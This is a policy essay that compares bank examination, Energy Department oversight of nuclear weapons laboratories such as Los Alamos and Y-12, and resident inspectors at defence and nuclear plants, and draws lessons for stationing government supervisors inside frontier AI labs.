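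Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar banks in other districts that ranked lower there. The top-ranked banks, which were closely watched, had steadier earnings, and their ratios of non-performing loans (loans whose borrowers have fallen behind) were 15 to 25 per cent lower. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. The top-ranked banks were about as profitable as the others and didn't grow significantly more slowly.

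This finding has two important limits. Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out that being the biggest bank in a region brings some unmeasured advantage, such as weaker competition. The giant banks also dropped out of the comparison because there were no similar banks to match them with. The study therefore covers mid-sized and fairly large banks, but leaves out most of those with a big dedicated team of examiners, which are the nearest parallel to a frontier lab.

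Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when supervision almost disappeared. In the 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly lent money for houses. In September 1983, the regional bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas at short notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and most of those who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions across five states. A separate corps of federal examiners checked the institutions' books, and they also did fewer examinations. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

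The reasons for the move had nothing to do with the condition of the savings associations, and the rules they had to follow did not change. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered associations in the district with those elsewhere:

- Risky property investments rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets more than elsewhere on average, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985.
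- Total assets grew 15 to 21 per cent more.
- Reported capital improved slightly, but only because of accounting devices. Core capital fell by about 1 percentage point of assets.
- The odds of failure rose by roughly 30 per cent. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 extra failures to the lapse, at a cost of some $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund.

The oil slump that hit Texas in those years does not seem to explain the result, because the same pattern appeared in a comparison of Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the district, which answered to other supervisors, showed no such change. The extra risk-taking also stopped growing when other districts lent the region 250 staff for six weeks in early 1986, even though those staff had known nothing about the institutions before they arrived. I think this is the strongest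 of the studies, but it shows the effect of removing nearly all supervision from an industry that Congress had just deregulated, so adding a tenth examiner to a team of nine would presumably do much less.

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied how the distance between banks and their examiners affects the banks. They used old internal telephone directories to trace the OCC's field offices over three decades. The OCC tended to merge a small office into a larger one nearby when the larger one was losing business, so the closures had little to do with the banks that the small office supervised. They compared those banks with others in the same metropolitan area at the same time. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017), they report that the ratio of core capital to assets fell by an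 additional 3.7 per cent after a closure, which would take a ratio of 8 per cent down to about 7.7 per cent. The ratio fell because the banks paid out more in dividends, which rose 10 per cent more than at unaffected banks. Bank failures increased two to three years later.

Opening offices had the opposite effect, and closing them made no difference to state-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC didn't supervise. The result is a bit surprising, because officials in Washington could read every bank's capital ratio in its quarterly filings. Gopalan and colleagues think nearby supervisors pick up information that isn't in financial statements, and they warn that moving supervisors away from banks to prevent capture can do harm. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, also found that banks affected by closures took more risk and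 that more of them failed in the 2008–09 crisis.

These results support having inspectors nearby, but the studies compared having a field office in the same town with having one further away. Nobody has shown that a desk inside the bank is better than an office across the street. The studies also cover ordinary financial risk across hundreds of banks, so they are weaker evidence on whether supervisors can stop one very large company from making one very bad mistake. The individual failures are more useful for that question.

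### Three failures

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when borrowers default. A trader in the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office had built positions so large that rival traders called him the "London Whale". A Senate investigation in 2013 found that the bank had told the OCC very little about this portfolio, and had said in January 2012 that it planned to shrink it. The portfolio then roughly tripled. The OCC stopped receiving regular reports on the office early that year, but did not notice until April, when the press reported on the trades.

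The examiners did not see the trades, partly because the bank kept them out of view. But routine risk reports showed that the office had broken its limits and had adopted a new model that roughly halved its measured risk, and nobody at the OCC asked why. The New York Fed had planned examinations of the same office in 2008 and 2010 but carried out neither. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later blamed competing priorities and staff turnover, and found that the New York Fed had not told the OCC about its concerns. The first remedy would take very little effort. Examiners could keep a list of the reports that ought to arrive and ask at once about any that don't.

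Wells Fargo gave branch staff sales targets that many could meet only by opening accounts customers had not asked for. The bank fired about 5,300 people over several years, then paid $185 million in penalties in September 2016. It later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts may have been unauthorised.

The OCC's resident examiners had evidence of the sales abuses. The agency's 2017 review found that, since 2005, reports to the bank's directors had listed sales abuses as a leading source of internal complaints and dismissals. In January 2010 examiners learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the sales incentives. The examiner in charge raised them with the executive who ran the branches, and she replied that the bank encouraged complaints and dealt with them properly. The reviewers found no record that anyone checked this. The examiners did not act, probably because they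 did not realise that the pay scheme was causing the abuses. Each complaint looked like a case of one dishonest employee. The examiners could have telephoned a sample of customers and asked whether they had wanted the accounts.

**Silicon Valley Bank**, a California lender to technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, to $211 billion in assets. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning, and regulators closed it.

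The Federal Reserve's review, published that April under Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had seen most of the problems but were slow to understand the danger and to act on it. They criticised the bank's liquidity planning in 2021 but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In three successive examinations they noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no finding on this until November 2022. The Fed was still preparing a confidential agreement to force repairs when the bank collapsed.

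People disagree about the reason. Barr's review described a shift in policy and culture that pressured supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting. His successor, Michelle Bowman, has argued that examiners spend too much effort on process and too little on core financial risks, and she commissioned a new review of the case. In September she said its early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). Both explanations fit some of the facts. The examiners produced many findings about governance before they produced one about interest rates. But they had spotted the interest-rate problem years earlier, and having to gather more proof is unlikely to have made them act faster.

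A wider legal right to information would not have made the main difference in any of these cases. Even at JPMorgan, which hid the most, the examiners could have demanded the missing reports.

### What has changed since 2025

Supervisors have fewer people than they did. In October 2025 Bowman told staff that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. That total excludes examiners at the regional Reserve Banks. Bowman had finished reorganising the Washington division by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). The FDIC also aimed in 2025 to cut about a fifth of its workforce.

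In October she announced a larger change. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve will group its bank supervision into five regions that follow state lines, each under one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Fewer regions may make treatment more consistent. The London Whale is a reason for some caution, because the New York Fed's 2011 reorganisation helped disrupt its oversight of JPMorgan.

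Examiners also face new limits on what they may cite. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement orders. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

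The rule also sets a common standard for matters requiring attention. According to the OCC (2026), the agencies want examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. Consumer Finance Monitor expects that examiners will have to tie each finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, whereas a gap in a bank's procedures might once have been enough. The FDIC is reviewing its outstanding findings and will close those that don't qualify under the new standard. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

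There is a reasonable case for this change. Banks complained for years about findings that concerned paperwork, and a team with 31 open findings at one bank may lose track of the two that matter. The change has also brought some openness, since the OCC published its internal manual on these findings for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). The risk is that examiners wait until the harm is easy to prove. In 2010, it would have been hard to show that the Wells Fargo complaints materially threatened the finances of one of the country's biggest banks.

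The new standard would be a poor model for AI. Most of what an inspector could find at a lab before a disaster is a process failure, such as a skipped review, an unread log, or an engineer with access he no longer needs. If officials had to show likely material harm before recording any of these failures, they would record very few.

### What carries over to an AI lab

Close supervision of frontier AI is affordable because few companies build it. Placing 20 officials at each of five labs would take 100 people. If a lab had 5,000 employees, its team of 20 would mean one official for every 250 staff, a far better ratio than the OCC had at JPMorgan.

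Like a large bank, a lab is too complicated for outsiders to check everything, so officials would have to rely heavily on its internal reports and test them selectively. Bank examiners' habits suit this well. An official could separately ask an engineer, a manager and the head of security who can copy the weights, then compare their answers. Comparing labs would also help, although an outlier is harder to recognise among only five.

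The speed of change in AI strengthens the argument for supervision. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision suits fields where the government is still uncertain about the risks, because officials can learn and adjust without waiting for new rules. But the banks' timetable would be too slow for AI labs, since a finding that takes 1.4 years to close could outlast several generations of models. A lab's supervisor would need deadlines of days or weeks for serious problems, and somebody with the authority to act that quickly.

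Much of what makes bank supervision work has no counterpart in AI. Large banks file the same forms every quarter, with the same definitions, so an examiner can compare two banks in an afternoon, whereas each lab keeps its training records in its own way. Bankers and examiners argue about how much capital is enough, but they broadly agree on what to measure and know that a low capital ratio is dangerous. Nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a model is to misbehave in internal deployment. Economists could detect the effects of supervision in loan losses and bank failures, but it isn't obvious what they would count at a lab.

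Banks also have a strong reason to accept examiners, because they can hardly attract ordinary depositors without federal insurance, which the FDIC can take away. The FDIC pays when a bank fails, so it has a financial reason to keep examining banks. An AI lab doesn't need this kind of insurance. Wills suggests instead a law that bars companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Without such a law, a government would have to rely on its contract with the lab, which it may be reluctant to cancel.

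## How the federal government oversees its national laboratories

The Energy Department has much stronger rights over its national laboratories than examiners have over a bank, because the government owns the laboratories. Since the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, the department and its predecessors have hired companies and universities to run them. Under a management and operating contract, the government owns the land, buildings, equipment and most of the records, and the contractor employs the staff and manages the work. The government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a fee. The department uses such contracts for 90 per cent of its mission, according to its Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

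Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, designs nuclear weapons and makes plutonium cores for them. The contractor is Triad National Security, a company formed by the research organisation Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. It answers to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

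### Who checks the contractor at Los Alamos

In May 2026, workers replacing a fan in the laboratory's plutonium building fitted a blank plate inside a ventilation duct. The plate affected the barrier that keeps contamination inside the building, but nobody told the operations centre, so its staff did not take the precautions the safety rules require. They noticed the omission the next day and declared a violation. Several organisations are partly responsible for catching mistakes like this.

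Triad makes the first checks on its own work. Major contractors must have a contractor assurance system, the set of procedures they use to inspect their own work, record faults, rank them by seriousness, fix them and report to the government. GAO explains in *DOE Contracting* (2026) that the department's officials are supposed to adjust how closely they check each area based on how well the contractor's system works. This saves effort if the system is good, but if a bad system looks good, the contractor misses faults and the officials also stop looking for them.

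NNSA's field office at Los Alamos is the nearest equivalent to a team of resident officials. Its facility representatives walk through the buildings, watch people work and can stop a job that looks dangerous. Their colleagues review safety documents, security and spending. NNSA also writes a yearly performance plan that sets goals and assigns part of an award fee to each. At the end of the year, it grades Triad on every goal and pays a share of the fee based on the grade.

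The Office of Enterprise Assessments, at the department's headquarters, has no part in managing the laboratories' work. Its teams inspect safety and security, sometimes by staging mock attacks. In 2024 it examined a representative sample of about 4,000 problems that contractors had recorded at nine sites. According to GAO, the office found that the contractors had handled 25 per cent of them inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements, lessons or suggestions, and had either done nothing about them or acted late.

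Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, outside the department, to advise on safety at nuclear weapons sites. It has resident inspectors at five of these sites, according to a Department of Energy (2026) briefing. They watch hazardous work in person and publish short weekly reports. The ventilation mistake appeared in DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week ending 15 May. Four weeks later, an inspector watched workers cut up a sealed box that had held plutonium, DNFSB reported. The board cannot give orders, and the department may reject its recommendations but must respond to them publicly. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can compel repairs, but the public rarely learns what they found.

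The department's inspector general investigates fraud, crime and mismanagement, and GAO audits the department for Congress. Both are independent of the officials who manage the contract, but they usually begin their work after something has gone wrong.

### Staff and fees

The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses* lists 85 full-time posts at the Los Alamos field office in the 2025 budget and 73 in the 2026 budget. The office costs $18.6 million in 2026, or about a third of 1 per cent of the laboratory's $5.4 billion budget, as given in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Workforce Will Level Off at About 20,000 By 2025* reported 17,244 people working at the site, including construction crews. With 73 posts, that would be one federal post for every 236 workers, close to the ratio of 20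 officials at an AI lab with 5,000 employees.

The number of people doing the work may be lower. In late May 2026, DNFSB inspectors reported that the field office was about 75 per cent staffed and that its managers expected to lose several more people, many of them in safety oversight. The staffing target was set before the recent increase in activity at the site. The inspectors did not identify any oversight tasks the office had dropped, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB inspectors raise concerns over NNSA staffing at Los Alamos* (2026).

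Triad's fees are small next to the laboratory's budget, but they are Triad's profit. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024) reports that Triad earned $25.4 million of a possible $27.8 million in award fee that year. A fixed fee of $25.1 million brought the total to $50.4 million. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) shows that Triad received 89 per cent of the next year's award fee, which is about $25.2 million of a possible $28.5 million.

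The grades are generous. NNSA found "a lack of urgency" in parts of Triad's construction work, with many important projects late and over budget, but still awarded 75 per cent of the money for that goal. Under the leadership goal, NNSA recorded that Triad had been slow to tell the local federal overseers about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and unplanned releases that it had to report to the state. NNSA added that Triad's assurance system did not consistently provide it with reliable information. It still graded Triad's leadership Excellent and awarded 93 per cent of the money for that goal, about $300,000 less than the full amount.

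Los Alamos is typical. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports that six other weapons contractors earned between 91 and 92 per cent of their available fee in the same year. The exception was the contractor at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which earned only about $13 million of the $32 million available for meeting clearly defined milestones. Officials seem to find it easier to withhold money for a missed milestone than for poor management, which they have to judge for themselves.

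### The raid on Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium cores. They got in by arranging a meeting with the plant's managers and Energy Department officials, supposedly about a terrorist threat. Rockwell International, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

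The Department of Energy had an office at the Rocky Flats plant while the violations took place, and its officials knew about at least some of them. A 1986 internal memo, which the FBI cited in its search warrant application, described some of the waste facilities as "patently illegal". The officials were also responsible for keeping the plant producing. Later in 1989, GAO found that the department's award fees at Rocky Flats did not adequately reflect the plant's environmental and safety problems.

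The government owned the plant, and its officials worked there and had the relevant facts in writing, so more access would not have helped much. Only outside agencies with no stake in production acted on those facts. Three weeks after the raid, Energy Secretary James Watkins announced that he would send teams of inspectors, known as Tiger Teams, to sites across the country.

### Three cases at Y-12

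The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb. Its guards practise against mock attackers with equipment like that of laser tag. A live exercise cost $50,000 to $85,000 in 2003, so the site first simulated attacks on a computer and then tested a few of them in live exercises.

On 26 June 2003 the guards fought off four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The federal manager of the site became suspicious and called in the inspector general. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test.

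The inspector general's staff then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that people had been rigging exercises since the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. They said managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose. Guards put the batteries in their equipment backwards, or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so that they could not be "killed". Somebody followed the mock attackers when they toured the site beforehand. The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees named by witnesses denied taking part. The guard company, Wackenhut, also helped plan the exercises that the government used to judge it.

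Nine years later, real intruders got in. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences around the building where Y-12 stores its uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its outside wall with a hammer. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes the security failures when activists broke into the site. Alarms went off at the fence, but a fixed camera covering that section had been broken for about six months. A guard using another camera missed the intruders, although they appeared on his screen. A second guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who often turned up unannounced.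 The first officer to drive over noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

The contractors and the federal officials had both received a daily list of broken security equipment and knew the backlog was growing. The officials told investigators that they could no longer intervene under the contractor assurance system. They believed they could not demand a repair as long as the contractor had identified the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. One said that officials had instructions to evaluate only whether the mission got done, not "how" contractors did their work.

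Self-assessment also misled headquarters. The federal site office sent favourable quarterly reports, which senior NNSA officials said were based on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA then used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. Headquarters regarded Y-12 as one of its better sites until the break-in. A separate federal inspection in May 2012 had covered only the alarm system. It found that the system would probably detect intruders, but didn't test whether anyone would respond properly.

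There were other causes. One company managed the cameras and fences while another, under a separate contract, supplied the guards. NNSA had told the site to plan for smaller security budgets, and the guard company had cut patrols. An official with the authority to order repairs could have had the camera fixed months earlier, though better federal oversight would not have prevented the guard's failure to look out of the window.

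The third case began a month after the break-in, when the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. On the night of 29 August, an inspector noticed a copy of the next day's test in the patrol vehicle of the guard supervisor escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traced how it got there. Headquarters had emailed the questions and answers to the plant's operating contractor and the local federal office to check for accuracy. The operating contractor forwarded them to the guard company, whose supervisors passed them to the guards.

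The supervisors said they had thought the test was a training aid. The inspector general doubted this because the document was marked as a test, and an officer who circulated it had warned colleagues by email that guards should not have it "in hand during an audit". The officer later gave his employer a copy of the email with the warning removed. He said the removal was an accident, but the company fired him.

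Headquarters had relied on the contractor to check the test because federal officials at many sites did not know enough about security to do it themselves. At Y-12, the federal security official who received a copy said commenting on it was not his role. The inspector general blamed this partly on an approach known as "eyes on, hands off". NNSA disagreed and blamed a contractor official for abusing the trust placed in him. Both explanations can be true, since the contractor official had access to the test only because the government needed his company to help check it.

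In 2015 the inspector general found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without meeting NNSA's requirement for an integrated security system, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste.

### The complaint that there is too much oversight

Laboratory directors have complained for decades that federal officials interfere too much. After the Y-12 break-in, Congress set up a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. The panel reported in 2014 that the relationship between NNSA and its laboratories was broken. It found that too many officials could stop or delay work and too few were responsible for getting it done. It also found that detailed rules, overlapping inspections and constant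 requests for data raised costs without making the sites safer. The panel wanted to replace award fees with fixed fees, because it thought award fees made contractors focus on pleasing the officials who graded them.

A national commission on the laboratories reached similar conclusions in 2015. It found that trust had eroded and that the department was telling the laboratories how to do their work as well as what to do. It wanted officials to set goals, demand openness, and give more freedom to laboratories that had earned it. The commission counted more than 50 earlier studies of the laboratories over four decades, many of which contained the same complaints.

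GAO had already rejected the main premise, telling Congress in 2012 that the problems it kept finding in the weapons complex came from ineffective oversight, not excessive oversight. The department had begun cutting its safety rules in 2010 to reduce the burden on contractors. In April 2012, three months before the break-in, GAO reported that the department had not established whether the benefits of the cuts would exceed the costs.

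Y-12 is a problem both for those who want lighter oversight and for those who want more of it. Its officials already let the contractor decide how to do the work, much as the commission would later recommend, and this was one reason a broken camera went unrepaired. The commission did limit its boldest proposal, letting laboratories follow ordinary industrial standards instead of the department's own, to work that was not nuclear, highly hazardous or classified. Y-12 also already had many reports, ratings and inspections, and more of the same would probably have produced more good ratings. The site lacked a federal official who understood the equipment, read the daily list and could order a repair.

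Neither supporters nor critics of close oversight have good measurements of its effects. Economists have compared hundreds of banks under closer and looser supervision, but a similar comparison is hard to make with only 17 national laboratories whose missions differ greatly. Most of the evidence consists of memorable failures and managers' complaints about paperwork.

### What GAO found in 2025 and 2026

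The department still relies heavily on contractors' self-assessment. In August 2026, GAO reported on three contractors that clean up nuclear waste at Hanford in Washington state, Idaho National Laboratory and Los Alamos, where the cleanup contractor is not Triad. Federal field offices had declared the contractors' assurance systems at Hanford and Idaho effective, but neither the field offices nor headquarters had defined "effective".

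At Hanford, the contractor's own review found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of 33 sampled problems in the two most serious categories. In Idaho, workers had 15 radiation-safety lapses in eight months, many of them simple failures such as not wearing a radiation badge. An official there said the assurance system could be called effective because it eventually revealed the trend, or ineffective because it let the problem recur 15 times. At Los Alamos, a 2023 review found that staff were reluctant to record problems and that managers pressed them to rank problems as minor.

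GAO found no evidence that any of the three contractors had lost money or received a lower rating because of a poor assurance system. In 2023, the year of that critical review, officials listed the Los Alamos contractor's progress on its system as a strength. Headquarters had not carried out its planned assessments of the field offices since 2020. The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which include defining what makes a system effective and writing consequences into contracts.

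The department expects to rely on these systems even more because it has fewer staff. Staffing at its cleanup office fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, according to GAO figures that the American Nuclear Society reported. Losing staff makes the problem harder to fix, since officials need time and expertise to judge whether a self-assessment is reliable.

The outside safety board has shrunk too. It should have five members and needs three for a quorum. A retirement in early 2025 left it with two, and it was still below quorum that August, as GAO noted in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. It then fell to one member, although its roughly 120 staff, including its inspectors, kept working, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board loses its power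 to issue formal recommendations and can offer only advice that the department is free to ignore. An AI inspectorate run by a board could lose its authority in the same way if a president made no appointments.

Overruns on NNSA's major construction projects grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and their combined delays grew from 9 years to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). GAO often traced the overruns to poor project management by the operating contractors, but also to weak suppliers and higher prices. These figures don't settle the argument about oversight, because Augustine and Mies might have blamed federal rules for some of the delay, and GAO would answer that officials should have caught the bad management sooner.

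### How a contractor AI lab differs

When NNSA replaced the company running Los Alamos in 2018, the site, the equipment and most of the staff stayed, and the work continued under new managers. An AI lab, by contrast, owns its premises, its models and often its computers. A government that dismissed an AI lab would lose the staff and, unless the contract said otherwise, the weights, so its threats of dismissal would be less credible to the lab.

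The government is nearly the only customer at Los Alamos. Nuclear Watch New Mexico estimates that work for anyone other than the Energy Department brings in about $225 million a year, mostly from other federal agencies. An AI lab also sells to the public and to other companies, often the same model it supplies to the government. Its managers have commercial reasons to release a model early and to keep officials away from work the government did not pay for. An award fee would also have less effect on them. Triad's entire award fee would be about half of 1 per cent of revenue at a company with $5 billion in revenue.

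The gap in knowledge would probably be wider at an AI lab too. Federal officials at many nuclear sites did not know enough to check a test for security guards, though the government had managed the field for 70 years. Officials at an AI lab would have to judge training methods that a few employees had invented in the past few months. The government also knows roughly how much uranium Y-12 should have, so a theft would leave a shortage that an inspector could measure, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and creates no shortage.

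All this would push officials at an AI lab to rely on the company's own safety reports, its equivalent of a contractor assurance system. They could reduce the risk by deciding in advance what counts as a failing system and by regularly rechecking a sample of the problems the lab ranked as minor. They would also need clear authority to order a repair, even when the lab already knew about the fault and had a temporary fix in place.

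## What a resident official in an AI lab would do

No American AI lab appears to have a resident official yet. But Defense Department staff have worked at aircraft factories for more than a century, and nuclear inspectors have had offices at power plants since 1978. A government could base most of a similar post at a lab on their jobs and those of bank examiners.

### Defence plant representatives

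In April 1921 the secretary of war telegraphed William Boeing that his company would build a new military aircraft. That June the government opened an office at the company in Seattle. The office was still there a hundred years later, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which now employs most of the Defense Department's plant representatives.

*DCMA Overview for "Defense Industry Leaders"* (Kidd, 2019) lists similar offices at Lockheed Martin and Raytheon plants. A typical office has separate groups for contracts, quality assurance, and engineering and manufacturing. Its staff assess the contractor's progress, authorise payments and accept finished products for the armed services.

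Acceptance is the government's formal agreement that a product meets the contract. Under DCMA's *Acceptance of Supplies and Services* (2025), only authorised staff may give it, and they need traceable evidence that somebody has completed the planned checks. Acceptance is mostly paperwork that releases payment. The checking comes earlier, and DCMA prefers to examine the contractor's process instead of inspecting every delivery. Representatives pick out the key requirements in each contract and watch the riskiest ones. *General Guidelines for Documenting Surveillance*, from the Defense Department's training university (DAU), warns them that work they don't document will be treated as if it didn't happen.

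A representative at an AI lab could refuse to accept a model until the lab produced the full test records for that exact checkpoint, delaying the lab's payment. However, the Defense Contract Management Agency does not carry out software acceptance on commercial off-the-shelf products, and if a contractor adapts one, the agency checks only the newly developed part. A lab that sold the government its ordinary commercial model with a few additions could therefore avoid the check for nearly all of it. To prevent this, the contract would have to require acceptance of the whole model.

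Plant representatives also have too much work for their numbers. *Workforce Modeling at the Defense Contract Management Agency Provides Useful Estimates* (Gates, Bicksler and Wingfield, 2026) reports that DCMA had nearly 10,000 civilians and about 500 military staff in March 2025 to cover about 17,750 contractor locations and 300,000 contracts. The agency's own model had estimated that it needed about 12,795 people for the 2024 fiscal year. *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) lists DCMA among the agencies in GAO's review of the department's staff reductions. In a separate review of equipment that contractors hold for the government, GAO found that officials had skipped some of the required oversight on five of nine major weapons contracts.

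### Nuclear resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Its inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, an early GAO review. A two-year trial beginning in June 1974 placed two inspectors at or near the plants, where together they could cover four sites. The NRC's commissioners approved the idea in 1977.

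Each plant now has at least two residents, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. A resident starts the day in the control room, finding out what changed overnight, then attends the plant's planning meeting and briefs the regional office. The resident spends the rest of the day reading operators' logs, watching tests and repairs, and checking that the plant has fixed the faults it recorded. Residents sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. Workers can bring safety complaints to them. A resident who finds a serious problem promptly tells the plant and NRC managers, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action.

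The rule on access, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the plant to provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector's conversations. Once past the identity and safety checks, the inspector gets "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Visiting inspectors have slightly weaker rights. In a 1980 opinion, NRC lawyers accepted that a plant could require an escort for them in its vital and radioactive areas, but nowhere else.

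At a lab, the equivalent would be an account with the same access to internal systems as a senior engineer's, and teams would get no alert when the official read their files. Outside specialists could have an escort near the machines that hold the model weights.

The NRC limits residents to seven years at one plant, and they also inspect other sites to stay objective. The programme has had trouble matching people to posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a recruit who did well in the course on one type of reactor and was then sent to a plant with the other type. It also cites an inspector general's audit in which residents wanted more technical and clerical help.

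According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, changes made in March 2026 cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, partly by reducing visits from regional specialists, and moved some inspections online. But two residents will stay at each operating plant, which suggests the agency values having people on site. Residents can learn what normal operation looks like more easily at a reactor than at an AI lab, because a reactor's equipment changes slowly and federal rules describe in detail how it should run.

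### What Wills and ARI propose

Wills would give AI supervisors wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. They could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level, which would also let them discover unannounced uses of a model. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one lab to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

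In the longer article behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts supervision of an industry only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal justifies giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the most doubtful, because nobody has yet shown that an official who watched a lab make a dangerous training decision would recognise it as dangerous.

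ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) describes a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks, that would examine the lab's conduct while other federal staff tested its models. Each group could catch problems the other would miss. Testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the lab had not responded, and examiners might find that the lab had never run its own tests.

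To show how this might work, ARI published a fictional scenario about a company called Unicorn AI, written by Morgan Plummer, who co-wrote the blueprint. In it, ten to twelve examiners are stationed at the company under an examiner-in-charge. They can read internal test results, reports from staff who attack the company's models, and records of who raised which concern with whom. They don't run the company, approve its research or sit in on product decisions. Because they are there every day, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two, and they ask why.

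In the story, Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally. A separate federal team then has 30 days to test a version without its usual safeguards. If the testers find no problems, the company can go ahead. This time, the testers get further with hacking tasks than Unicorn's own staff did, far enough to cross a threshold in the company's published safety framework. The examiner-in-charge sends a findings letter to the chief safety officer, who has seven days to reply with a plan. Unicorn holds the model back in the meantime because its framework requires it to, and the two sides settle the matter privately within a few weeks.

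The examiners also check the company's figures on how much of its research it has automated. Unicorn reports every quarter what share of its computing power goes to autonomous work and how much of the output a human reviews. The examiners file their own estimates, and a wide gap between the two prompts an investigation.

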